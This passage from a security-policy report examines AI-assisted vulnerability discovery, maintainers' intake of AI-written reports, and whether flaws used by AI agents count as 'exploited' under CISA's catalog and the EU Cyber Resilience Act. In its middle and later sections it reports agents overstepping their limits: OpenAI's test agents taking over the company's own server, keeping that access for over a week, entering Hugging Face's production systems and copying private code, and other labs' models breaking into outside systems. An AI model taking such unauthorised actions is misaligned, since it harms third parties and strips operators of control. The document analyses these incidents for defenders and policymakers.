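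Garrity, who writes for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, doubted an earlier version of the confirmation rate, partly because the ledger then held more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when editing its details requires a new one. Garrity had better grounds for criticizing the bookkeeping, because the dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202. Anthropic's November correction also suggests that the two duplicates it had recorded by then were far too few.

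Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that makers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to take its word for the rest. The ledger partly answers the second objection. Anthropic publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding before it can publish the details, so anyone can check later that the details haven't changed. But a hash doesn't show that an unpublished finding is real.

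Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. This is the company's best-known figure, and it is broader than those on the dashboard. If the model assigned most of the severity ratings, the gap that Garrity found suggests that maintainers would rate many of these flaws lower.

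*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that agents run by the security company Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during an incident response. Mandiant includes only true positives in that count. Its agents test each suspected flaw with several automated validators, and consultants then reproduce the attack, discard false positives and duplicates, and prepare the report. Over ten months, the same system produced tens of thousands of findings but only 12 CVE numbers, with another dozen findings still going through disclosure. The 100 flaws were probably in the client's own software, which a client can fix without a public record.

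Less evidence is available for other programmes. Johnson, a CyberScoop reporter, credits Claude Opus and XBOW, an automated bug-hunting tool, with finding "hundreds" of flaws, but does not give a separate count for each tool or say how many flaws were fixed. OpenAI announced in 2025 that its systems had found zero-days but gave no total, and the PHP flaw that Calif found with GPT‑5.6 Sol is a single case. Google's Big Sleep agent found memory flaws in the database engine SQLite in 2024, which is too long ago to indicate what it can find now. These figures measure such different things that they can't be used to rank the programmes.

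### The Project Glasswing study

None of these totals shows how much the strongest models added, because publicly available AI tools were improving at the same time. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to isolate the effect of Glasswing using CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026. Twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic, gained official access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and IBM joined in May. Mosk compared the monthly number of published flaws in these 13 organisations' products with the number for 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after.

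Mosk chose Chinese firms because they could not have had the model. Anthropic's terms have barred Chinese-owned companies since September 2025. Many other large firms might have had access, because in June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations without naming them. Many of the Chinese firms also make comparable products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. In simplified form, Mosk estimates:

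log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws published in a firm's products that month, and "access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect absorbs changes common to all firms. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2, adding about 36 flaws per firm per month, compared with an earlier average of 29. The assumption looks reasonable, because the two groups did not diverge significantly before the partners had the model, and the same test with a made-up launch date one year earlier shows no effect.

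Disclosures of flaws with an above-average impact rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the additional flaws were not trivial. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which means the firms were not simply publishing a backlog of old reports.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison, the estimated increase was only about 40% and statistically weaker. That comparison ended in May, before any of those firms could have joined, so it covers just the first two months of access, when the effect was still growing.

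Flaws credited to internal teams at the average Glasswing firm grew from about four a month to 32, but this accounts for only about a third of the rise in disclosures. Reports from outsiders, who mostly had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled, and most of that increase came from newcomers. If newcomers with public AI tools preferred famous American products to Chinese routers, Mosk's method would attribute some of their finds to Glasswing.

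Established researchers behaved differently. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese makers. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. If the shift is real, better tools at the largest companies are leading researchers to report more flaws to other companies.

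Mosk found no sign that the large makers fixed reported flaws more slowly, and can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the measure includes only flaws that makers have fixed and disclosed, so it may miss a large backlog. The Glasswing firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, which is few compared with the ten thousand serious ones that Anthropic and its partners had found by May.

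Relative to Chinese firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds from its earlier rate of 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably; the share fell because the firms published many more flaws, most of which no attacker was using. Mosk calls the decline in the share suggestive, and the counts are too imprecise to exclude a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

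Mosk acknowledges other limits. CVE records leave out flaws that a firm knows about but hasn't published. Anthropic chose the participants. Chinese firms disclose under stricter national rules. They also had domestic AI tools, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos over those tools rather than the overall effect of AI. The study also doesn't measure the patch gap.

### How two open-source projects coped

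Microsoft and Google have whole departments to handle extra reports, while curl has only a handful of trusted people and has repeatedly changed its rules to protect them.

From 2019, curl paid a bounty of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg considers the bounty quite successful and counts more than $100,000 paid for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But the prospect of $10,000 also attracted people who submitted whatever a chatbot produced, generally labelled critical. Besides the question on its form, curl tried public shaming, which helped a little, and bans, which reporters could evade by opening a new account the next day. It ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

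Reports of invented flaws nearly stopped that spring. Better models helped, and the end of the bounty may have too. The number of reports kept growing even without a reward. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that the team was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever. A valid report takes far more work than an invalid one. The team has to verify it, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, draft a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. In a later post, Stenberg (2026) counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities so far that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

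curl responded by closing for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the project would neither accept nor handle vulnerability reports in July. One reporter wrote to his private address anyway, and he ignored the email. The maintainers rested and returned to the features they had neglected. Stenberg judged the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he conceded that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. Flaws don't wait for maintainers to come back, so a pause is easier to defend as a way of keeping the team together than as a security measure.

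Since 26 October curl has asked reporters to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of its reports fall below high severity. Attackers can read about these flaws before users have a corrected release, but Stenberg accepts this because the flaws are minor. curl can't just refuse these reports, because another organisation could then issue the CVE number on appeal.

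After the 45 mostly trivial findings in November, Stenberg wondered whether curl should stay in Anthropic's programme. But in September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, and curl moved its next release up two weeks to fix it. Maintainers who ignore a source because it sends too many minor findings risk missing a serious flaw.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, decided to run AI searches for bugs itself. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* argues that AI-generated reports will arrive anyway, so it is better to produce them on the projects' own terms. The Foundation first invited projects to write threat models stating which components matter, whom the software trusts and which attacks are out of scope. The committees behind 75 projects did so, and security staff checked every document.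 In August 2026, the Foundation scanned 230 repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5.

The preparation cut the cost of a scan by about a fifth, because the model did less work to rediscover decisions the project had already documented. It also let maintainers set aside findings outside the threat model, which take up much of the curl maintainers' time. Each finding came with a draft patch that had passed a separate review, and the reports listed the most urgent fixes first, based on how people use the software. Apache says there were few false positives but publishes no totals for findings or fixes, so it is hard to tell how much work the approach has saved its volunteers.

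TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, including patching. This could help, but if the credits pay only for the use of AI models, they will do less for a project like curl, where Stenberg wants companies that depend on the software to fund more developers.

### What a maker's intake should look like

Most of the advice in the guide that CISA and its partners published in July 2026 suits AI-written reports, though the guide doesn't address them specifically. A maker should publish the minimum that a report must contain, such as a summary or a proof of concept, and describe an ideal report, with a minimal proof of concept, an explanation and an impact assessment. Reports should go through a channel separate from customer support, whose staff might overlook or accidentally reveal them. The maker's staff then assess the risk, for instance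 with SSVC, and develop a fix. They should let the reporter test the fix, and they should also look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product. CISA and its partners also want makers to track the number and quality of submissions and adjust the process accordingly.

Some of this advice depends on the maker having employees to spare. CISA and its partners recommend fixing flaws before developing new features. The maintainers of curl in effect did this, and had almost no time for anything else until they stopped taking reports. The guide also suggests that makers consider bounties, which worked for curl only while writing a plausible report took real effort. CISA and its partners do recognise that expectations differ for open-source maintainers.

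For a small project, the most useful suggestion is probably to let a coordinator such as CISA receive the reports, assess the flaws and assign CVE numbers. This moves the work to people who do it full time, but they can be overloaded too. Anthropic says independent human review is the slowest part of its process. *Policy Pulse* recommends that makers require evidence in a machine-readable form and group duplicates aggressively. Software could then do much of the sorting, leaving people more time to judge whether a bug is dangerous.

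## Deciding whether an agent's use counts as exploitation

The curl maintainers can usually assume that nobody has used a newly reported flaw in an attack. JFrog and the MONAI Label maintainers could not assume this, because agents had already used flaws in their software on real machines. Someone then has to decide whether to label such a flaw *exploited*. If it is labeled that way, the embargo is shorter, defenders look for intruders, and patching it takes priority over thousands of other flaws.

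CISA's decision is the most influential because US federal agencies must act on its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and CISA urges everyone else to do the same. European law has its own definition of active exploitation, which determines when a manufacturer must notify the authorities.

### CISA's three conditions

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing. The flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation in the wild, and a clear action for affected organisations to take.

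Active exploitation means that an actor has run malicious code on a system "without permission of the system owner". Failed attempts count, including attacks on a machine that lacks the flaw or on a *honeypot*, a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders. CISA adds that the actor must intend the exploitation to succeed and that the attack must happen in real time. It makes no distinction between past and current exploitation.

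CISA does not count scanning, security research on an exploit, or proof-of-concept code as exploitation, even if the code is public. A flaw can go on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities after a single attack, but not before, no matter how easy or difficult it is to exploit.

The security company runZero explains that CISA must observe the exploitation itself or hear of it through trusted channels. Outsiders rarely see this evidence. When SecurityWeek noticed that some listed flaws had no public reports of attacks, CISA told the publication that attackers had exploited every one of them.

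This definition predates the incidents of 2026 and does not mention AI agents. CISA wrote it to accompany *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog. The directive's own wording is narrower, requiring an exploit "actively used to exploit public or private organizations by a threat actor". A *threat actor* is normally a criminal group, a government or someone else with hostile aims, and an AI company's test hardly fits that description. BOD 26-04 replaced the directive in June 2026. CISA (2026) described the new directive's purpose as fixing high-risk flaws quickly while deferring work on the rest.

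CISA's wording of the third condition also varies. Its explanation of the criteria refers to a "clear remediation action", such as an update from the software's maker. When CISA announced a new form for nominating flaws, it asked for "clear mitigation guidance". A mitigation can be a temporary measure, such as blocking access to a server, so this version is easier to meet.

### Applying the definition to agents

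#### An agent exploits its operator's own server

OpenAI's agents took control of an Artifactory installation that OpenAI ran. If OpenAI was the actor, this cannot be exploitation, because a company can't enter its own server without its own permission. If the agents were the actors, their takeover meets the definition of exploitation, because OpenAI had not allowed it.

Treating the agents as the actors is closer to how people think about employees. An employee who uses an ordinary login to seize administrator rights has broken in, even though the company hired the employee and owns the server. The comparison is imperfect because an employee can be held responsible and an agent can't. But CISA's definition is for deciding what to patch, which doesn't require assigning blame.

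OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software and had switched off safeguards so that they could, but that permission covered only the targets in the test. It had given them access to Artifactory to fetch packages, and it calls their actions unintended. Similarly, a penetration tester hired to attack one server has no permission to attack the server next to it. If OpenAI had told its agents that they could attack anything on the internal network, the same commands would have been authorised testing, and OpenAI would have had no exploited flaw to report, even though the logs would be identical.

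CISA's test for intent requires only that the actor meant the exploitation to succeed, so malice isn't necessary. The agents kept using their access for more than a week after the June takeover, which is hard to call an accident. If AI models have no intentions, as some might argue, the only relevant intentions were those of OpenAI's staff, who didn't want the agents to do this. But that reasoning would also mean that no agent acting against its operator's wishes could ever exploit anything, however much damage it did.

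The definition therefore covers this case, but the fit is imperfect because "in the wild" suggests a target outside the attacker's own premises. CISA says little about what the phrase means beyond requiring that the attack happen in real time.

#### An agent enters another company's system during a test

The intrusion into Hugging Face is easier to classify as exploitation. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and OpenAI could not agree on its behalf, so the access was unauthorized whether the actor was OpenAI or its agents. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They were trying to get in, even if their goal was to find answers to test questions.

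CISA's exclusion for security research does not cover OpenAI's case. The test had a legitimate purpose, but that does not replace the owner's consent. The same reasoning applies to the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta have reported.

CISA's catalog lists flaws with CVE numbers, not intrusions. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using login details that users had exposed online, and an exposed password has no CVE number. An intrusion that harms another company can therefore leave less trace in the catalog than the takeover of a server inside the operator's own network.

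#### Attackers' agents use a flaw they found

In the MONAI Label case, a person directed the agents to target universities that had not given permission. The agents found the flaw themselves, but that doesn't affect whether the definition applies. Neither does the tool they used, since the same commands would have been legitimate if a university had ordered them.

Much of the campaign would not justify a KEV listing. The agents' password guessing, for example, involved no particular flaw and failed. But if they had run their exploit against a MONAI Label server, that would have counted as attempted exploitation even if it had failed.

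#### Someone stops an exploit before its use

Google's case from May is the hardest to call exploitation, even though the criminals' intent was the most clearly hostile. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Help Net Security that criminals often use zero-days in fast mass attacks "like the one this actor planned" (*Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, 2026). But CISA's definition requires somebody to have run code against a target, so a plan does not meet it. Until someone does, the criminals' script is in the same category as a researcher's proof of concept.

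It is unclear whether the criminals had tried the script on anyone. CISA would count even a single failed attempt against a real machine as exploitation, but outsiders can't check its catalog for the bug without knowing the product's name.

CISA's definition thus excludes a flaw that criminals are about to use against many victims, but includes one that only a laboratory's agents have used, on the laboratory's own server. A defender trying to predict attacks might prefer the opposite. CISA's approach has the advantage that attacks leave evidence, whereas plans are hard to prove and are often not carried out.

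### What CISA listed

On 27 August 2026, CISA listed two flaws that OpenAI's agents had used in July. The agents began using CVE-2026-66384, an Artifactory flaw, on 9 July and used CVE-2026-53362, a Linux kernel flaw, on 19 July. Both uses took place on OpenAI's own systems, so they belong to the hardest of the four cases. CISA later listed the MONAI Label flaw and CVE-2026-82329, an Artifactory flaw with a more ordinary history.

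| Flaw | Publicly known users | First known use | Listed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory: CVE-2026-66384 | OpenAI's agents, on OpenAI's systems | 9 July | 27 August | 49 |
| Linux kernel: CVE-2026-53362 | OpenAI's agents, on OpenAI's systems | 19 July | 27 August | 39 |
| Artifactory: CVE-2026-82329 | Outside attackers, probably | Within days of 28 August | 2 September | 5 at most |
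| MONAI Label: CVE-2026-133968 | Attackers' agents, on at least one university server | 8–10 September | 23 November | 74–76 |

#### The flaws OpenAI's agents used

The August listings came one day after OpenAI published its technical report describing the agents' use of both flaws. CISA gave no reasons, but the timing makes the report CISA's most likely source. If so, CISA accepted an operator's account of its own incident as reliable evidence, and treated an agent's unauthorised use of a flaw on its operator's server as exploitation in the wild.

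No other exploitation of either flaw appears to have been publicly known at the time. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, connected both listings to OpenAI's agents, and Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, mentioned no other attacker. This evidence is stronger for the Artifactory flaw than for the kernel flaw, because the agents had adapted a kernel exploit that anyone could find online. Other people could easily have used it too, and CISA may have known of some who did. The Artifactory listing is therefore the better precedent for how CISA treats laboratory accidents.

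People have long complained that the catalog is slow. jericho.blog's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts* (2024) argued that CISA lags behind mass exploitation because it demands strong evidence, and that services with looser definitions warn their customers earlier. The 49 days in this case probably had another cause. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), the flaw's CVE record appeared only on 12 August, and OpenAI's full account came two weeks later. Unless OpenAI told CISA privately, CISA had almost nothing to investigate, because the agents' operator was also the only known victim.

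#### MONAI Label and the need for a remedy

The MONAI Label listing narrowly met the third condition, because CISA had a patched release to point to. When Amazon made the attack public on 20 November, the maintainers had corrected the source code but had not released a version that users could install. Suriq's Jack (2026), in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968*, dates the corrected version, 0.8.6, to 22 November, one day before the listing. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, also told readers on 24 November to upgrade to 0.8.6.

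It could probably have listed the flaw without one. In explaining the criteria, CISA allows for removing a product that users can't update, and recommends using a workaround rather than leaving a product open to attack. The current instructions are similar. In the August entry for Artifactory, which cyber.trackr.live's *CVE-2026-66384* reproduces, CISA tells agencies to apply the maker's mitigations, or to stop using the product if none are available. Owners of a MONAI Label server could restrict access to it or turn it off for a few days.

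The third condition depends partly on how badly people need the product, so a specialised research tool meets it more easily than an operating system does. runZero gives the example of an unpatched flaw at the core of Microsoft Windows, which CISA would not list if the only remedy were for millions of federal users to give up their computers.

The first condition may have caused more delay. The MONAI Label flaw's CVE record appeared on 20 November, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), and CISA listed the flaw three days later. So most of the two and a half months between the attack and the listing passed before the flaw was public.

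Amazon had confirmed one victim by then and suspected a second. CISA doesn't require many known attacks before listing a flaw. On the same day, it listed one in N-able MailAssure, an email security service. N-able told The Hacker News that its investigation had so far found exploitation on only one server (*Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day*, 2026).

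#### An ordinary case for comparison

JFrog announced CVE-2026-82329 and released fixes on 28 August. By 1 September there were reports of attacks, which began days after the disclosure according to *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026). CISA listed the flaw on 2 September. The sequence suggests outside attackers learned of the flaw from the announcement and targeted customers who had not yet updated.

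Within a week, CISA added two Artifactory flaws to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. Somebody was using one against JFrog's customers at the time, while AI agents had used the other seven weeks earlier inside the company running the agents. That difference mattered a great deal to customers deciding what to do that afternoon.

### What JFrog and other agencies told defenders

JFrog's customers had received less information in July. Dan Goodin reported, in an article that fast-feed reposted, that the 27 July release notes listed nine fixed flaws without mentioning that anyone had exploited any of them. A JFrog representative declined to give details, such as the conditions an attacker would need to exploit them.

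On the same day, JFrog's chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, wrote publicly that OpenAI's models had used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. But customers could not tell from his statement which of the nine flaws the models had used. Administrators work from release notes and CVE numbers, and a company with time to assess only two or three of the nine could not know which to choose.

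JFrog had good reason not to explain how the exploits worked, because technical details might have helped attackers before customers had updated. That risk is a much weaker reason for not marking which flaws somebody had already exploited.

The Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL) published a more informative advisory on 31 July, nearly four weeks before CISA's first listing. It stated that an OpenAI model had used the Artifactory flaws as zero-days to reach the internet and attack a third party. It rated the likelihood of abuse as medium and the potential damage as high, so readers could see that the agency was worried but did not consider widespread attacks certain.

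However, the Dutch advisory was too broad. It covered at least ten CVE numbers and linked the model's activity to every one, but OpenAI's later report does not support that link for all of them.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes that on 11 September CISA added two more Artifactory flaws to the catalog, CVE-2026-42016 and CVE-2026-42018. The advisory doesn't identify who had used them. CVE-2026-42016 was also in the Dutch advisory, so a customer who read both notices could not tell whether CISA had evidence of new attacks or was recording what OpenAI's agents had done in the summer.

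The Canadian agency wrote that "open-source reporting" indicated exploitation of CVE-2026-82329 in the wild, so readers could tell that it was relaying other people's evidence. CISA's catalog does not distinguish between relayed evidence and CISA's own.

### The case for listing, and the case against

The simplest argument for calling these flaws exploited is that an agent used each of them to do something the system's owner had not allowed. An agency that knew this and left the flaws off a list of exploited vulnerabilities would have to explain why, and would lose some trust when the facts came out.

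The label also warns defenders that a working exploit exists, which matters because many flaws that look dangerous in theory are nearly impossible to use on a real installation. CVE-2026-66384 has a severity score of only 5.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs an account and a particular configuration. Many organisations would leave such a flaw unpatched for months, but agents used it. Agents are also good at combining minor flaws that a busy administrator would assess one at a time.

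If CISA excluded laboratory accidents, an AI company would also have an incentive to call an unauthorised break-in a test, and outsiders would need the company's own logs to prove otherwise. OpenAI's decision to let the June test continue showed that early assurances that an agent is under control are not very reliable either.

The case against counting the agent's use as exploitation rests on the catalog's purpose. CISA tells organisations to use the catalog to find the flaws that are "causing immediate harm based on adversary activity". OpenAI had shut down the tests in July, and as of 27 August no public evidence showed that CVE-2026-66384 was causing immediate harm or that an adversary was using it. A defender who saw the listing could still reasonably conclude that criminals were attacking Artifactory servers through this flaw.

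Such a mistake creates extra work because CISA's entry directs agencies to follow its "Forensics Triage Requirements" as well as update the software, so staff have to look for signs that someone has already broken in. That search is sensible when attackers are active, but when the only known intruders were OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's machines, staff will probably spend many hours looking for break-ins that didn't happen. The problem is worse for the kernel flaw because Linux runs on far more machines than Artifactory does.

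The catalog is also useful because it is short. When CISA had listed 1,000 flaws, about 250,000 were known. AI companies run many hacking tests, and if accidents in those tests became a regular source of new entries, defenders might begin to treat a KEV listing as one more severity score. This is a concern for the future, because few such cases are known so far.

It is also debatable how much we can infer about criminals' abilities from an agent's success. In its August update, JFrog wrote that the full chain of events had taken 3 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) and had involved models sharing knowledge. Few criminal groups could pay for that much computing, but the figure covers the whole chain, including failed attempts, so we can't infer from it what finding one flaw would cost. Rediscovering a flaw also becomes much easier after a fix is public, since an attacker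 can study what the maker changed.

The arguments for listing are stronger overall. Without a warning, an organisation can lose its systems, while an unnecessary warning takes up staff time. An exemption for laboratories would also depend on claims that outsiders could not check quickly. But the critics are right that the listing misleads people about who is attacking and whether the attacks are continuing, which CISA could correct without removing the label.

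### Keeping the label and adding context

CISA could keep such flaws in the catalog and record who used them, where, and under what control. The catalog already has one field of this kind, which records whether attackers are known to have used a flaw in ransomware campaigns. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) lists the value for MONAI Label as "Unknown", which means CISA has recorded no confirmed link to ransomware.

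For CVE-2026-66384, the added text might be: "An AI developer's agents exploited this flaw on the developer's own systems, without authorisation, in July 2026. The developer reports that it has stopped the activity. No other exploitation was known on 27 August 2026." The entry for CVE-2026-82329 would record attacks by outsiders on Artifactory customers. Both flaws would stay on the list, and administrators with limited time would know which to deal with first.

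The statement about other exploitation would probably be the most useful part, because administrators mostly need to know whether somebody is attacking organisations like theirs. Whether an AI or a person ran the exploit matters less to them. In the MONAI Label case, a hostile group was breaking into universities, so its use of agents would be secondary.

CISA's deadlines can't be used to tell who is attacking, because they follow from other features of the flaws. CISA gave agencies two weeks to deal with CVE-2026-66384 but only three days for the kernel flaw, although the same company's agents were the only publicly known users of both.

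CISA would often depend on the operator's account, and the operator has an interest in describing an accident as contained. CISA could reduce this problem by attributing the claim to its source, as the Canadian agency did with press reports, and by accepting "unknown" as an answer. "Unknown" would be common at first. Hugging Face could tell that its attackers were AI agents, but it learned whose they were several days later. A defender should treat an unidentified intruder as hostile until there is evidence otherwise.

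Context also goes out of date. "No other exploitation known" might be correct on Thursday and wrong by Monday, particularly since attackers can learn from the listing that the flaw works. An administrator who put off the update because of the note would then be worse off than one who never saw it. Each note would need a date, and CISA would have to revise it when new evidence arrived, which is more work than adding an entry once.

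Finally, many organisations never read the entries. CISA recommends patching tools that import the catalog automatically and prioritise everything in it. These tools could not use a sentence of explanation, so the context would need fixed values that software can read, alongside an explanation for people. Until the tools' makers added support for those values, their software would still give a laboratory accident the same priority as a criminal campaign.

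## Notifying authorities and the owners of affected systems

CISA's catalog lists flaws that US agencies must patch, but a listing doesn't oblige a software maker to report anything. Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required makers of software sold in the EU to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in their product. That law doesn't require an AI company whose agent found and used the flaw to tell anyone, although the EU's AI Act may require it to report the accident.

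### What makers must report

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Most of its rules apply only from December 2027, but its reporting duties started earlier. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), these duties cover products already on the market. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, adds that they continue after a maker stops supporting a product, though makers don't have to search old products for exploited flaws.

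Article 14 of the regulation, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires three reports from the maker. The early warning is due within 24 hours of the maker learning of the exploitation, and lists the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available. The second report is due within 72 hours of the maker learning of the exploitation, and describes the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the maker has done about them and what users can do. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, and covers the flaw's severity and impact, the fix, and whatever the maker knows about the malicious actor.

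The maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally to ENISA at the same time. The CSIRT then shares it with its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, the CSIRT can delay sharing the report, for example while the finder and the maker are still coordinating a fix.

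Makers must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The law sets no deadline in hours, but a CSIRT can warn users if the maker is slow to do so. JFrog's release notes of 27 July, which did not mention exploitation, came out before this duty began.

Only makers and open-source stewards must now report exploited flaws, so NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is too broad in saying that "all entities" must. Stewards are organisations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use, and ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that they report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. Amazon found the attack on MONAI Label on 10 September, one day before the duties began, and the maintainers merged their fix in October. If nobody supplies MONAI Label commercially and no organisation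 counts as its steward, nobody had to report that attack, even though the attacker was plainly malicious.

Hosted services are another gap in the CRA. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that a standalone online service is not a product under the CRA unless it performs a function that a product depends on. A copy of Artifactory that a customer installs is a product, but the CRA probably did not cover the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

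Anyone, including an AI company, may report a flaw voluntarily. A CSIRT that learns of an exploited flaw this way must inform the maker without undue delay. Reporting doesn't in itself increase the reporter's liability. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists voluntary reports as a future feature of the platform, so a company may have to contact the CSIRT directly for now.

### Whether an agent can be a malicious actor

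Under the EU's CRA, a flaw is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The regulation doesn't define "malicious actor". CISA's definition doesn't require malice, only that the actor intended the exploit to succeed.

In ordinary language, a malicious actor wants to do harm or at least profit from it. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure what their models could do. Anthropic concluded that its models had behaved recklessly when they broke into outside systems during tests, and it found no attempt at concealment. Recklessness usually falls short of malice. Recital 68, in the explanatory text before the articles, also supports excluding such accidents. Under it, flaws that people discover "with no malicious intent" during good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. The compliance vendor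 Sorena reports that the Commission's FAQ applies this to laboratories and bug bounties too, unless there is reliable evidence of malicious exploitation.

However, the recital is about *discovering* flaws, and about testing that promotes the security of "the system owner and its users". Hugging Face owned the system that OpenAI's agents entered, and nobody was testing it for Hugging Face's benefit. The agents took production credentials and copied four private code repositories, as a malicious intruder would. A maker's other customers are in the same danger whatever the intruder's motives were, because a working exploit exists.

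The narrower reading probably fits the text better. If lawmakers had wanted to cover every unauthorised use, they could have referred only to the owner's permission and left out the word "malicious". An agent that attacks its own operator's server during a test therefore almost certainly falls outside the definition. An agent that enters another company's systems is a closer case, but the wording still favours excluding it if nobody intended harm. When criminals direct the agent, the definition clearly applies, because the criminals are the malicious actor and the agent is their tool.

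A maker can rarely check an AI company's account of its own intentions within 24 hours. The company might be wrong about who controlled the agent, or someone else might be using the same flaw. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law's meaning, but a maker in doubt should report, because an unnecessary notification takes a few hours of work and a missed one could leave other customers exposed.

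The CRA separately requires makers to report severe incidents, even when there is no malicious actor. In its early warning, the maker must state whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which implies that incidents without them can count. Recital 68 describes these incidents as ones that affect how the maker develops, produces or maintains its product. If a laboratory's agent got into JFrog's build servers in a way that put customers at risk, JFrog would probably have to report it even if everyone agreed it was an accident. The deadlines are again 24 and 72 hours, with a final report one month after the second.

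### An example from Monday at 09:00

Suppose an AI company emails a product's maker at 09:00 on Monday to say that its agent has exploited a flaw in the product on another company's server. To be safe, the maker treats this as malicious exploitation. Its staff spend six hours examining the logs and reproducing the flaw.

| Time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The email arrives, and the maker starts checking it |
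| Monday, 15:00 | The maker is reasonably certain that the report is true |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Deadline for the early warning |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | The maker publishes a workaround |
| Thursday, 15:00 | Deadline for the fuller notification |
| Wednesday, two weeks after the workaround | Deadline for the final report |

Under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, the reporting deadlines run from 15:00. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a maker becomes aware when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. The guidance isn't binding, so a careful maker would count from 09:00 and send the first two reports six hours earlier. The reporting platform doesn't yet record when a maker became aware of an exploited flaw, so the maker needs its own record of what it knew and when.

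The quality of the email affects when the maker's reports are due. If it includes logs, version numbers and a reproducer, the maker may be certain within hours. If it only claims that "our agent compromised your product", the check could take days, which would push back the deadlines. The final report is due two weeks after the workaround is available, even if a permanent fix is still a month away.

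Nothing that happened before Monday affects the schedule. If the agent used the flaw for ten days before the AI company noticed or reported it, as with the June flaw that OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July, the maker is still on time. The CRA can make a maker act quickly once it learns that a flaw has been exploited, but it does nothing to make the AI company tell the maker.

### China's two-day rule

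China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, also require the maker to report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, within two days. In the example, the report is due on Wednesday morning, between the EU's deadlines for the early warning and the fuller notification.

The larger difference is what triggers the duty to report. A Chinese maker has to report a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it, so it doesn't matter whether the agent was malicious or had permission. This makes the rule easier to apply and tells the state about far more unpatched flaws. Critics have long worried that Chinese intelligence agencies could use those reports for attacks. The EU receives reports of fewer flaws, but those flaws are by definition already known to an attacker, and its system sends the reports to several governments. Either database would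 be a valuable target.

### What the AI Act requires of AI companies

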